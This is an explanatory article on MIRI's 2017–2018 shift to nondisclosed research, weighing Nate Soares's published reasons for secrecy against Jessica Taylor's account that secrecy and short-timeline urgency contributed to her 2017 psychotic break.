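# Research secrecy and organizational culture around MIRI: the 2021 accounts and the dispute over their causes

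## MIRI, CFAR, Leverage and the move to closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep very capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe. In 2017 it began keeping much of its research private. In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area group, published an account of the harm she had suffered there. Within days Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, published her own account, which described a psychotic break in October 2017. In a later post she named MIRI's secrecy rules among the causes. Some people who knew the same circle instead blamed psychedelic drugs and a group of friends who distrusted MIRI, an explanation she disputes.

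Taylor did not claim that secrecy was the only cause of the harm. The dispute is over whether, and how much, it contributed to harming her or anyone else who worked under such rules. Nearly all of the evidence comes from people describing, years later, an office and friendships they had shared.

### The organizations and the people

LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI, connected these people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it, and his long series of essays, the Sequences, gave its readers a common vocabulary. Many of them call themselves rationalists. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor recalls turning down a machine-learning job at Google and taking a pay cut, partly to work among people who arranged their lives around those essays.

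Yudkowsky had founded MIRI too, around 2000. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, back to his work. By 2017 Nate Soares was setting the institute's strategy. MIRI spent just under $2.1 million that year, according to its *2017 in review* (2018). In December, MIRI (2017) told donors that its earlier plan had been to level off at 13 to 17 research staff, a size it had not yet reached. Much of the published work was mathematics and decision theory with no immediate engineering use. MIRI called the aim "deconfusion", meaning research that makes a vague problem precise enough to work on. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

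The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), led by Anna Salamon, ran workshops that taught techniques for thinking better and changing one's habits. In *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), a LessWrong thread, a former CFAR employee lists from memory six full-time staff in October 2015, not counting two people who arrived that month, and nine staff in October 2018, three of them part-time.

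Leverage Research began in 2011 under Geoff Anders. Its members wanted to improve the world as effectively as they could, and they put much of their effort into psychology, studying how people think and interact and how to make them more capable. In the early years they lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and later in Oakland. In the thread on Curzi's post, a visitor who spent a couple of months with the group in 2014 recalls that members worked about 80 hours a week and thought human nature could be changed almost arbitrarily. A sister organization, Paradigm Academy, trains individuals and incubates startups, according to the EA Forum entry on Leverage. The original project broke up in 2019, but an organization of the same name continues and gives its mission as studying and supporting science, especially early-stage science. Curzi's account concerns the original group,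 which writers on LessWrong call "Leverage 1.0", as in the title of *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021).

MIRI and CFAR were closely linked. Salamon sat on MIRI's board while she ran CFAR, and she helped with MIRI's recruiting events. The two organizations jointly ran a summer programme for would-be researchers and a four-and-a-half-day workshop called "AI Risk for Computer Scientists", which admitted only people a MIRI recruiter thought were probably good enough to hire. One of the first engineers MIRI hired in 2017 had attended its first summer fellows programme. In November 2018 MIRI told applicants that they would need to be in Berkeley to work on its most exciting projects. It also suggested "just hanging out with folks in or near MIRI" as one way to get used to an outlook that most newcomers found strange.

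A colleague could easily also be a friend or a housemate. Taylor writes that her social life took place mostly inside this community, and that one of her most important friendships, with a housemate, grew largely out of a shared interest in self-improvement. They spent much of their time together "debugging", the community's term for conversations in which one person helps another find and change mental habits. She sees both upsides and downsides in having so little separation between work and the rest of life. The overlap also makes it harder to identify causes. A researcher who heard something frightening about AI over dinner, from a housemate who also worked at MIRI, would have trouble saying whether the employer had any part in it. Taylor concedes something similar, as she thinks it is harder to hold an organization responsible around MIRI and CFAR than at Leverage, which had a clearer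 boundary.

### AGI, timelines and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. MIRI's staff thought it was likely to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, especially if developers built it with brute-force methods that nobody could interpret.

Short AI timelines and fast takeoff are distinct beliefs that people often hold together. "AI timelines" are estimates of how many years remain until somebody builds AGI. "Fast takeoff" is a scenario in which AI reaches roughly human ability and then far surpasses it too quickly for others to react. A person could expect AGI in five years followed by slow, visible progress, or expect nothing for fifty years and then a leap within a week. Short timelines raise the worry that little time is left to do the research, while a fast takeoff would make it matter enormously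 which group gets there first. In the posts, Taylor mostly discusses timelines.

Accounts differ on how short those timelines were. MIRI reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that its senior staff had come to think shorter timelines more likely than before, citing, among other things, the victories of DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, over top human players. Its researchers had no consensus, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that there would be no AGI by, for example, 2035. Taylor remembers more urgency. At a conference at Asilomar in early 2017, she heard another attendee remark on a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AGI was 5 to 15 years away, and leaders in her own circle put it at probably less than 20. These reports do not flatly contradict each other, since an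 average across staff can hide a few senior people who expect AGI much sooner, but the published estimate does not convey the urgency Taylor describes.

Worry about AI timelines can be a reason for secrecy because safety research may unintentionally help others build more powerful AI sooner, which is called capabilities spillover. Someone who works out how a machine could pursue a goal reliably also learns something about building machines that pursue goals. When MIRI closed off part of its work in 2017, one of its stated aims was to lower "the risk of marginally shortening AGI timelines".

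### Information hazards

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This definition is broad enough to cover both the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a plot spoiler. MIRI's concern is closest to what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, in which a general idea is dangerous even without details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom catalogued these hazards but left open how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable.

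On LessWrong the term was shortened to "infohazard" and came to suggest something narrower: an idea that harms the person who learns it. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, wanted to reserve the word for that case, where the hearer would say "Don't tell me that" for their own sake. His everyday example is the ending of a book one is still reading. He would also much rather nobody had the DNA sequence of smallpox, but reading it would not damage anyone's thinking. He complained that talk of ideas that hurt the thinker had given "infohazard" strange and mystical connotations, and that people were now applying the same word to facts whose danger is mundane. He settled on "exfohazard" for information that endangers everyone. One commenter objected that people in biodefence already used Bostrom's broad sense and ought to keep it. LessWrong's *Information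 Hazards* page covers both cases, giving as examples a formula for cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes great mental harm.

The ambiguity is awkward here because the dispute involves both kinds of information. MIRI's policy concerned research results that might speed up AI, which are exfohazards in Yudkowsky's sense. In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor also writes about the other kind, frightening scenarios that her job required her to think through and that she believes contributed to her psychosis.

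### Secrecy towards outsiders and between colleagues

"Secrecy at MIRI" could mean that MIRI kept its results from the public while its members talked freely among themselves, or that it kept its members from knowing about one another's work, which is usually called compartmentalization.

Most of what MIRI published about its research secrecy concerns outsiders. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because of some specific benefit to safety. MIRI said this would make it easier for its researchers to talk to each other, because they could wait to weigh an idea's dangers until they were thinking of distributing it widely. Previously they had weighed the dangers "before internally sharing insights".

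Taylor describes nearly the reverse. As timelines shortened, she writes, many researchers moved to secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. She says she and others were told not even to ask colleagues what they were working on, on the grounds that someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it was secret. Instead, they were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. The 2018 announcement contains no such rule compartmentalizing research. The closest it comes is describing "closed" rooms and retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared afterwards except perhaps through a long process and with everyone's support. Presumably this sometimes kept participants from telling colleagues who had not been in the room, though MIRI does not say so.

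A researcher who can't share work with the public loses publications and outside criticism but still has colleagues to talk to. A rule against asking colleagues what they are working on takes away some of that contact too. Anyone who claims that secrecy hurt researchers at MIRI therefore needs to say which kind of secrecy did so. Taylor describes both kinds, since she also says that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AGI might arrive.

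### From 2015 to 2021

According to Nirit Weiss-Blatt's *The Rationality Trap* (2025), an essay strongly critical of the rationalist community, Taylor joined MIRI in August 2015. By 2016 Taylor was leading a new research programme there on aligning advanced machine-learning systems.

MIRI dates its turn towards secrecy to early 2017. In its review of that year, it wrote that it had been "increasingly adopting a policy of not disclosing" many results since then. It had disclosed part of this change in its spring 2017 strategy update, where it said that a set of new and exploratory research directions would stay "non-public-facing at least through late 2017" and that it would reconsider the arrangement in the autumn. MIRI added that it had done unpublished work before but now meant to do more. The same update mentions Taylor as one of three researchers working on a problem in the theory of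 induction, so she was still on the staff when the closed projects were under way.

Later in 2017 the researchers on the machine-learning programme left for other projects, "on good terms" in MIRI's words, which was the main reason that spending differed from the forecast. The review does not name them. Taylor, who had led the programme, left MIRI that year. In October she had a psychotic break, with what she calls intense scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of doing wrong or being responsible for harm. In December MIRI told its donors that any project fit to build AGI safely would need, among other things, strong operational security and "research closure". MIRI's general nondisclosure policy became public in November 2018.

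The personal accounts appeared three years after that. Curzi's is dated 13 October 2021. Taylor published her first post less than a week later, prompted partly by Curzi's account and partly by another writer's remark that established rationalist communities had norms that prevented such things. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known writer in the same community, replied in the comments with the rival explanation. Taylor answered him on 18 December in *Occupational Infohazards*, where she states that MIRI's information-security policies contributed to her psychosis.

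Taylor had left MIRI before it announced the 2018 policy that most people now associate with its secrecy. According to MIRI's own documents, however, the practice began in early 2017, when she was there. She can therefore testify to the rules of 2017 as she experienced them, but only people who stayed on could say whether the 2018 policy relaxed or tightened them.

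## MIRI's reasons for keeping research closed

MIRI explained its nondisclosure policy in a post on 22 November 2018. The post appeared under Nate Soares's name, though MIRI noted that other staff had contributed text and ideas and that Soares endorsed the result. He claimed only that his reasons showed how he was thinking, not that they ought to convince any rational person in his position. One reason he gave was that secrecy relieved a strain on researchers, who could think more freely once they knew that nobody would pass on what they said. This matters for the later dispute because Taylor's account describes the opposite effect.

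AI researchers routinely post their papers in a free online repository before peer review, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's decision to keep its research closed the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous work. In practice, the policy was somewhat flexible. Evan Hubinger, who came to MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he and MIRI had agreed to keep his research public by default. One commenter on his post understood the policy to mean that work should be made public without any bureaucracy if everyone in the research programme thought it obviously should be. On this reading, the policy was meant to spare researchers from having to decide about publication too early. That is one person's interpretation, but Hubinger's arrangement fits it.

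### Why MIRI saw little to gain from publishing

Soares begins with what he thought MIRI was for. Most of the world's work on AGI safety, as he saw it in 2018, already aimed at outreach or at building up the field, so MIRI would do more good by going straight at the core technical problems. Publishing is one of the main ways a research group influences its field, and a group that has stopped trying to do so has less reason to bother. (This premise had lapsed by the time of MIRI's 2024 strategy update.)

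Another reason was speed. Soares wanted to clear up the basic confusions about alignment before anybody built AGI, and writing papers or defending half-worked-out intuitions to sceptical readers took time away from that. He also suspected that some of the confusions could be cleared up only after others, and that small groups had often done this kind of work in the past. If so, a larger audience would not necessarily speed up the work.

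Soares also doubted that outsiders would get much from ideas at such an early stage. His example was Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most practical scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's research was at best at the Faraday stage. Even its finished theories had no immediate use for engineers. Logical induction, for instance, is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. People building machine-learning systems were not using it and were not supposed to. Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood the purpose of the research, and he inferred that they weren't benefiting much from it.

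The Faraday example supports Soares's case less than it appears to. According to MIRI's own post, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. That supports not pressing rough notes on everyone, but if Faraday had kept his notes internal, Maxwell could have read them only after being recruited. Soares does allow for sharing unfinished work with an outside project that showed a commitment to the common good, a serious attitude to security and a strong interest in deconfusion, but such a project would have to ask for research it had never seen.

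MIRI's later experience also suggests that exposition can help research as well as take time away from it. In its 2019 fundraising post, MIRI listed *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a public paper by Hubinger and four co-authors, among the year's publications and reported that producing it had significantly clarified matters for MIRI itself. This is only one paper, and perhaps an unusually suitable one. But writing for outsiders forces authors to work out what they mean, which should have some value for an organization whose whole aim was to become less confused.

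### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Unlike the earlier reasons, which explain why MIRI might not bother to publish, capabilities spillover is a reason to withhold results deliberately. Soares uses two branches of mathematics to explain why MIRI could not tell how much to worry about spillover.

Interval arithmetic is the harmless case. Computers store most numbers only approximately, and small errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic keeps track of them by handling each quantity as a pair of bounds. An ordinary program asked for the square root of 2 returns a single, slightly inexact number. An interval program given a quantity between 1.9 and 2.1 returns two bounds for its square root, roughly 1.37 and 1.45. Developing this method properly takes careful thought, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. Its only purpose is to ensure that the error is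 no larger than the user assumed. If insights about alignment are like this, they make AI safer without bringing AGI any closer, and Soares says that MIRI should then spread them as widely as possible so that developers use them.

If MIRI's insights are like probability theory, publishing them might help other people build powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. Probability theory alone can't identify pictures of cats, and a programmer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it. But probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning and still underlie it. Someone who judged the theory by its immediate uses would have missed this.

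Soares did not say which of the two MIRI's work resembled, because he thought it very hard to know in advance. A better understanding of how to aim a powerful system at a chosen task might serve only as a safeguard, or it might suggest new ways of building such systems. He concluded that MIRI should be slow to release research, possibly very slow, since it can take a long time to see where an idea leads. Waiting also kept MIRI's options open, because it could later give a result to everyone or only to other closed safety groups, but it could not withdraw one it had published.

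This shows that spillover is possible but gives little idea of how probable it is. The same reasoning seems to apply to almost any basic research on intelligence, including much that universities publish routinely. Soares has some grounds for treating MIRI as a special case, because its new projects included a search for entirely new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. MIRI said it was not trying to compete with existing methods on speed or efficiency. But if the projects had succeeded, their results would have been somewhat closer to a usable design than most mathematics is. How seriously to take the danger therefore depends a lot on how likely one thinks MIRI was to succeed.

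### What researchers reported from closed rooms

Soares writes that many of MIRI's researchers flinched away from having new ideas because they knew a safety insight might also help somebody build AI, and they usually had not taken the time to work out whether each one would. So they held back, partly without realizing it, from a wide range of thoughts that may have included most of the deep ideas MIRI was looking for. In his view, researchers who expect to publish everything limit their thinking to ideas that are fine to share with everybody, which excludes the enormous number that are only probably safe.

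MIRI tried to reduce researchers' inhibition through closed rooms and retreats, where it says researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Soares says he was among those who had noticed the inhibition, and that it is hard to appreciate how much attention goes into wondering how one's research will look to others until one has spent a long stretch in a closed room. Some of the fears about particular ideas later seemed paranoid or silly even to MIRI, but he says people still benefited from leaving those fears for later.

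This is thin evidence. MIRI doesn't say how many researchers reported the effect, whether anyone felt no difference, or how long it lasted. The reports come from MIRI employees and appear in a post defending the policy. A retreat also takes people away from their inboxes and puts them among colleagues with the same interests, which might well loosen up a brainstorming session even without a promise of secrecy. And people can feel freer without having better ideas. But part of the claim is about how the researchers felt, and they are the best witnesses to that.

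The passage also resonated with at least one person in another field, David Manheim, who said so in the LessWrong comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the post. He explained that people in biosecurity avoid publicly discussing how to prevent the things they fear, in case they give someone ideas, and that keeping what they think about separate from what they discuss is a real burden. His comment is awkward support for the policy, though, because the people he describes bear that burden precisely because they keep secrets. Closed research lets colleagues speak freely with each other, but they must then keep what they discuss from everyone else.

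Soares and Taylor could both be right. The relief Soares describes depends on being able to talk freely to the other people in the room. If MIRI also told researchers not to ask one another about their projects, as Taylor says it did, it removed much of that relief. A retreat is also little guide to what it is like to keep the same secrets for years in a community where the people at dinner may work somewhere else.

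### How urgency enters the argument

Soares says the worry that MIRI's ideas could spill over into capabilities work matters less if timelines are short. If deep learning is already on the brink of AGI, nobody has time to turn MIRI's abstract ideas into new capabilities, and most of the ideas' value would come from applying them directly to deep-learning systems. Spillover is mainly a danger when other people have years to develop an idea, so his reasoning for secrecy is not simply that AGI is near and MIRI might hasten it.

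Haste therefore supports the policy mainly because keeping research closed saves time and improves focus. Soares did not consider focus a major reason on its own. Ben Pace, commenting in Bensinger's thread, gave it more weight, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on how three years of working in isolation, from 1945 to 1948, had given him lasting confidence in his abilities. But Grothendieck was praising solitude, and a mathematician who works alone can still publish. MIRI could have relieved its researchers of any duty to write papers and still let them post whatever they liked. Soares's case for keeping results internal by default therefore depends on either the worry about spillover or the freedom of mind that comes from a promise that nothing will get out.

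Soares's premises are also each strongest under a different forecast of when AGI will arrive. If AGI is near, speed matters enormously but spillover matters least, and any finished result has to reach developers quickly. Soares concedes that a late release leaves others less time to build on the work and makes them likelier to waste effort rediscovering it. If AGI is decades away, spillover is at its most serious, but the hurry is harder to justify. Soares answers that people at MIRI disagreed about timelines, and that he would not commit the organization to a course that was safe only if timelines were short, which makes the policy a hedge. That seems coherent, but it means that a researcher who was certain AGI was five years away would have had less reason than most to fear that MIRI's theoretical ideas would speed it up.

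Soares also says that MIRI's ideas are of little use to outsiders and that outsiders might use them to build AI. These claims are compatible if the ideas are useless now but become useful after five or ten years of further work. He must then assume that the people building AI would eventually pick up theory that he says they were ignoring.

The argument that secrecy let researchers think more freely is different, because it depends on what they feared, whether or not they were right to fear it. Soares explains that many ideas near alignment count as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", partly because of the conservative security mindset that MIRI tried to encourage in its staff. The policy therefore relieved a strain that MIRI's own culture had helped to create. If the danger was real, it made sense to teach researchers to see it and also to let them stop thinking about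 it for a while, but if it was slight, MIRI could have given them much the same relief without secrecy by telling them to worry less.

### Costs the post concedes and costs it leaves out

Soares openly acknowledged many of the drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and harder to raise money from donors who could see less of its work. It would do less to speed up other people's research and would get less useful feedback from visitors and scientists elsewhere. Keeping research private would also bring "social costs and logistical overhead". He planned to offset the recruiting losses and wasn't very worried about the lost help to others, but he expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full. He also regretted that MIRI would collaborate less with the few outsiders pursuing the same questions. The best he could offer was an invitation to get in touch,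 and perhaps to join.

These costs had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and less interest in outreach, and Soares expected that, on balance, the policy would speed up its research significantly.

Soares never explains the "social costs", which could range from awkward conversations to losing touch with friends. This is the only item on the list that might refer to the wellbeing of the people keeping the secrets, as the rest are obstacles to the work. Elsewhere in the post, he says that MIRI values weekends, holidays and avoiding burnout, but this is in a discussion of pay and conditions, and he does not connect it with secrecy. He also does not discuss what happens to a researcher who leaves after several years with little published work to show the next employer.

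A second commenter on *What I'll be doing at MIRI* warned against accepting secrets lightly, quoting advice given to a friend who was looking for a job in AI alignment. After accepting one wrong secret, the commenter said, people find it too much effort to talk to outsiders, because they fear letting something slip, and they can no longer give the real reasons for their beliefs. The commenter worried mainly that such people drop out of public discussion, but the same habit could also isolate them in private.

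The post also treats lost feedback as a matter of slower progress. In another comment in the LessWrong thread, John Maxwell raised a different risk, that a whole team may overlook the same fatal flaw. He cited a description of a NASA practice in which three independent teams write the same software and the final system goes with the majority, on the grounds that all three are unlikely to make a mistake in the same place. Several AI safety teams might protect one another in a similar way, and might even merge the best parts of their approaches. Secrecy keeps teams independent, but nobody can compare or combine designs if one team won't show its own.

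### What future recruits would read

Donald Hobson, another commenter in Bensinger's thread, thought Soares had forgotten about trainees. He argued that AGI was probably far enough off that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. A bright student who might work at MIRI in five years would be reading its existing work now, partly to find out whether they could do that sort of research, and would have been thinking along the right lines for years by the time they joined. Hobson suggested that MIRI put work online once it understood an area well enough to be confident the work was safe, but he didn't want it to broadcast its discussions. If formal papers took too long, he thought dedicated readers would make do with rough scraps.

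This is a good objection because it answers the complaint about how much work it takes to write up research, without requiring MIRI to publish anything it thinks is dangerous. It depends on AGI being some way off, though MIRI's own staff estimated in 2017 that there was a good chance of this.

Nobody from MIRI answered Hobson in the thread. The fundraising appeal that MIRI (2018) published within days of the policy contains a partial reply. MIRI was still hiring, slowly, for Agent Foundations, its older and more mathematical programme, and much of the material for that programme remained public. Candidates could work through exercises by MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, follow a reading guide, read recent results and discuss the problems with MIRI's staff on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. MIRI usually filled those posts with people it had come to know in these ways, or through visits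 and its summer programme.

MIRI most wanted to expand its closed projects. It aimed to add ten research staff over 2018 and 2019, and by late November it had added two. For the closed projects it wanted strong programmers and did not require a doctorate, a machine-learning background or previous research experience. Soares believed that the new work no longer required as close a match in research taste, so an engineer could presumably learn it after arriving. If he was right, Hobson's objection is stronger for the mathematical jobs, even though their reading material was still available, than for the engineering jobs, which had none available.

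That did not help people who wanted to work on the same problems without joining MIRI. A commenter called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI system tries to do, agreed with Hobson. TurnTrout understood why MIRI was closing its research and thought the policy might be beneficial, but said it would be frustrating to spend a doctorate duplicating insights MIRI already had.

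## The argument that secrecy and urgency harmed researchers

The drawbacks that Soares conceded in 2018 mostly affected MIRI's work and people who hoped to join it. Taylor describes harm to the researchers themselves. In her account, MIRI taught her to see herself as someone who might accidentally do immense damage, and secrecy then made it hard to test that belief or discuss it with anyone who doubted it.

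### What happened to her in 2017

Taylor left MIRI in June 2017. According to *Occupational Infohazards*, she had a psychedelic trip in Berkeley that September or October, lost three nights of sleep and began to hallucinate. Friends looked after her at home for about a week before her parents took her to an emergency room. She then spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months. While psychotic, she believed she was intrinsically evil and might harm people nearby just by moving. She says in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she took psychedelics as part of an overly ambitious attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once.

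So she was no longer working under MIRI's rules when she broke down. The rules could still have contributed, since she says she already had most of the symptoms on Curzi's list of cult after-effects earlier that year. Her argument is therefore about strain that built up over months and continued after the job ended.

Much of Taylor's evidence is the resemblance between her work and her delusions. At MIRI she thought about AI systems that might create something like hell, and a few months later she believed that she had created one. This is good evidence that her work shaped the content of her delusions, but weaker evidence that it caused them, because a person who becomes psychotic for some other reason will presumably also draw on whatever has been occupying her mind. A commenter complained that Taylor made her psychotic break sound like a foreseeable result of her job. Taylor answered that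 her account showed a natural progression of thought, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

Scott Alexander had blamed a friend of Taylor's for the psychosis. In the *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* comment thread, she said that she had a political motive to stop people singling him out, which had probably made her writing more lawyerly, though she also thought he was not a primary cause. Several commenters objected that she presented her inferences as events. One noted that Soares had acknowledged that Taylor felt coerced into a way of seeing things, whereas she had written that she was coerced. Taylor told Soares that she wasn't accusing him of doing it on purpose. The distinction between what happened and what she inferred comes up repeatedly, because much of her argument depends on what she took other people to mean.

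### Small acts with enormous consequences

Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when somebody would build AGI. She says people discouraged her because they thought a real conversation about timelines among rationalists would make AI come sooner and so make it more dangerous. The post would have contained no new algorithm. She later published similar forecasting work, and in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* she invites readers to judge how dangerous it is. She had spent more than a year among people who encouraged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post could help destroy the world. She suggests it is unsurprising that she then came to believe she could do the same through subtle movements of her mind.

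This step is smaller than it seems, because anyone who accepts the warning about the blog post already believes that one person can help end the world with a small act whose effects they will never see. It is also hard for them to know when they have been careful enough, since a conversation or a line of thought might be as dangerous as the blog post. Taylor describes worrying that she was destroying everything by "going down certain mental paths". Over time she also came to feel more responsible, because she kept noticing that other people weren't up to solving the alignment problem and concluded that it was uniquely her job.

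A warning like this would have little effect on someone who dismissed it, and Taylor did disagree with MIRI's leaders about how soon AGI would arrive. But disagreeing could make her feel arrogant, just as deferring could make her feel guilty. Someone in the community told her that if she doubted AGI was near, she must think herself better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging how well people reason. Taylor adds that Yudkowsky himself would reject that way of arguing.

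Soares does not recognize the outlook that *Occupational Infohazards* describes. In his reply, he agrees that people alive today, especially those working on AI, have an extreme ability to affect the future. But he thinks MIRI's researchers have less of it than researchers at the top AI labs, and he does not expect them to cause astronomical harm by default. If humanity did destroy itself, he wouldn't blame alignment researchers more for having been closer to the events. These differences are real but easy to lose in conversation, because the claim that your work may affect everyone who will ever live is more memorable than the qualifications.

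MIRI's 2018 post partly corroborates Taylor. Soares offered closed research as a remedy for researchers' fear of their own ideas, which suggests that the fear came first. Taylor's "more than a year" also points back to 2016, before the date MIRI gives for its turn to secrecy. In this part of her argument, then, the belief about the stakes seems to cause most of the harm, and short timelines worsen that harm by putting the catastrophe only a few years away. Secrecy contributes by making silence the default, so that anyone who wants to speak has to justify it. Taylor complains that people constantly encouraged her to consider the harm that publishing might do, but never the harm of concealing things.

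### Frightening ideas that were hard to discuss

Taylor also says that thinking about AI systems torturing astronomical numbers of people was part of her job. She reasons that MIRI expected her to think about AI strategy, and that people there thought such outcomes unlikely but bad enough to matter for strategy. Yudkowsky had written about an AI that pursued the exact opposite of human values, and had proposed precautions against building one by mistake. She says Soares talked about "hellscapes" that might come from an almost aligned AI that recognized consciousness was important but was badly wrong about what people value. MIRI's leaders were also considering mathematical models of agents that extort one another by committing to threats in advance.

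A commenter doubted that anyone at MIRI had told Taylor to imagine these things in detail. Taylor agreed that nobody had, but said the research around her implied it. Soares recalls mentioning hellscapes rarely, and mostly to explain why he wasn't worried after someone else had raised the subject. He thought that only a tiny fraction of possible futures have anything to do with human values, and that a civilization accurate enough to reach one of them could probably reach a good one. He says he has never thought in depth about fates worse than death and recommends against it. Taylor replied that she makes no distinction between mentioning something and talking about it. She remembered him drawing a graph on which the value of the future dropped below zero when alignment was good but not excellent, and she did not recall having asked about the subject.

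Both memories could be accurate, since a listener may still be thinking about a passing remark months later. Soares concedes something similar. He had used vivid words because he wanted to speak frankly in private, but he has since learned that casual talk of huge disasters might trigger psychotic episodes in predisposed people, which he finds a compelling reason to leave out the vivid examples.

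In *Occupational Infohazards*, however, Taylor puts more weight on having such ideas and usually being unable to talk about them than on the ideas themselves. She compares this to the stress of a spy whose secrets could put other people at risk, and says that the more she talks about her experiences, the calmer she feels.

This argument holds only if the silence covered what frightened Taylor; a ban on publishing would not be enough. She describes a broader silence that came from the discouraged blog post, the secret mathematics of extortion, the rule against asking colleagues about their projects, and pressure not to criticize the leadership. If she thought an idea might harm whoever heard it, she could not confide in a friend without worrying about harming them. During her psychosis she was distressed that people were covering up her mental state, but also thought that perhaps they should,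 in case it harmed someone.

Still, Taylor talked to several friends in 2017 about what she saw as harmful behaviour around her, and she says it was a relief. Secrecy at most reduced the number of people she could speak to freely, though it may have kept her from talking to the most useful ones, colleagues who knew the same ideas and could have told her how seriously they took those ideas.

Her best example of MIRI's leaders looking after her mental health on these matters is that they referred her to Salamon to learn how to cope psychologically with keeping secrets. She never took this up. She did not trust Salamon to put her welfare ahead of political loyalties, and she thought the offer amounted to advice on how to "shut up better". A kinder reading is that somebody at MIRI understood that secrets were a burden and tried to help. Even so, a lesson in keeping quiet would not have given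 her someone to talk to. Almost all the harm in this part of the argument comes from secrecy rather than urgency, since an eternity of torture is horrible to contemplate whether AGI is five years away or fifty.

### Rules that suggested distrust

Soares disputes how the rule against asking colleagues about their research came about and what it said. As Taylor understood it, the rule implied that researchers might have bad motives. She argues in *Occupational Infohazards* that information helps well-meaning people do good and malicious people do harm, so keeping researchers uninformed makes more sense if one suspects their motives. She spent a lot of time before and during her psychosis wondering whether her own motives were bad.

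The inference is weak. An employer could trust everyone's motives and still want fewer people to know, because well-meaning people can reveal secrets by accident and capabilities spillover can happen without bad intentions. Taylor says she heard other explanations and found them unpersuasive, but as one commenter pointed out, she doesn't say what they were.

A secrecy rule can hurt a researcher who misreads it, for example if she already fears she is dangerous and takes the rule as a sign that her employer agrees. This is most likely when the employer explains the rule badly and the researcher has already learned to examine herself for hidden faults, which the community's habit of debugging encouraged.

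A friend of Taylor's called the rule a standard cult tactic for keeping victims from talking to each other. The same commenter thought the comparison failed, because cults separate their members to stop them discussing how the group treats them, which nobody had forbidden MIRI's staff to do. Taylor answered that the research included decision theory, and that talking about it was one way to discuss whether the security policies were a good idea. This reply is not very convincing, because people can complain about a policy without using decision theory.

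Taylor connects the urgency to what she heard about MIRI's rivals. She once suggested persuading people at DeepMind to care about alignment. By her account, Yudkowsky and Soares told her this was naive, because DeepMind would continue dangerous research even if given good reasons to stop, and MIRI should therefore try to develop precursors to AGI first. She took this as a lesson in "conflict theory", the view that people disagree because they are fighting over something, as opposed to "mistake theory", the view that someone is wrong and an argument might help. She then asked why there wouldn't be such conflict within MIRI too.

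Soares says he endorses talking to the leaders of AI labs and has done so himself. He meant that changing minds takes a lot of time, and he did not expect it to happen soon enough. Taylor added his correction to her post and accepted that time matters even if the disagreement is an honest mistake, though she still remembers him calling persuasion intractable. In his version, short timelines matter even more because they leave no time to win people over. A listener could easily conclude that arguing was useless and that the people at DeepMind were opponents. But the rule of secrecy between colleagues gave Taylor a reason to extend that suspicion to the people she worked with. Keeping results only from outsiders would not have done so, and might well have drawn the staff closer together.

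### Reasons that nobody could check

Taylor's most general charge is that the justification for the secrecy was itself secret. MIRI asked a lot of its staff and donors because of extraordinary claims about its potential impact. It withheld the information they needed to evaluate those claims, on the basis that it was dangerous, and also withheld whatever would have shown them that the danger was real. *Occupational Infohazards* compares the result to a black hole that drew in resources and information but "never let a sufficient justification escape". Taylor concludes that people were left to submit to the personal authority of MIRI's leaders.

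Her example is the mathematics of extortion and commitment, which MIRI kept private to avoid consequences that were mostly never specified. Someone who has seen neither the result nor a description of the harm can judge the need for secrecy only by how much they trust the person asserting it.

The charge is too strong if it means that MIRI never gave reasons. Soares set out his general case for secrecy at length in November 2018, and anyone can criticize it. But he did so seventeen months after Taylor left, and a general case can't show that a particular result is dangerous. Every organization that keeps secrets has this difficulty to some extent. One way around it is to let a trusted outsider examine the secrets and report whether they deserve protection, but Taylor mentions no such arrangement.

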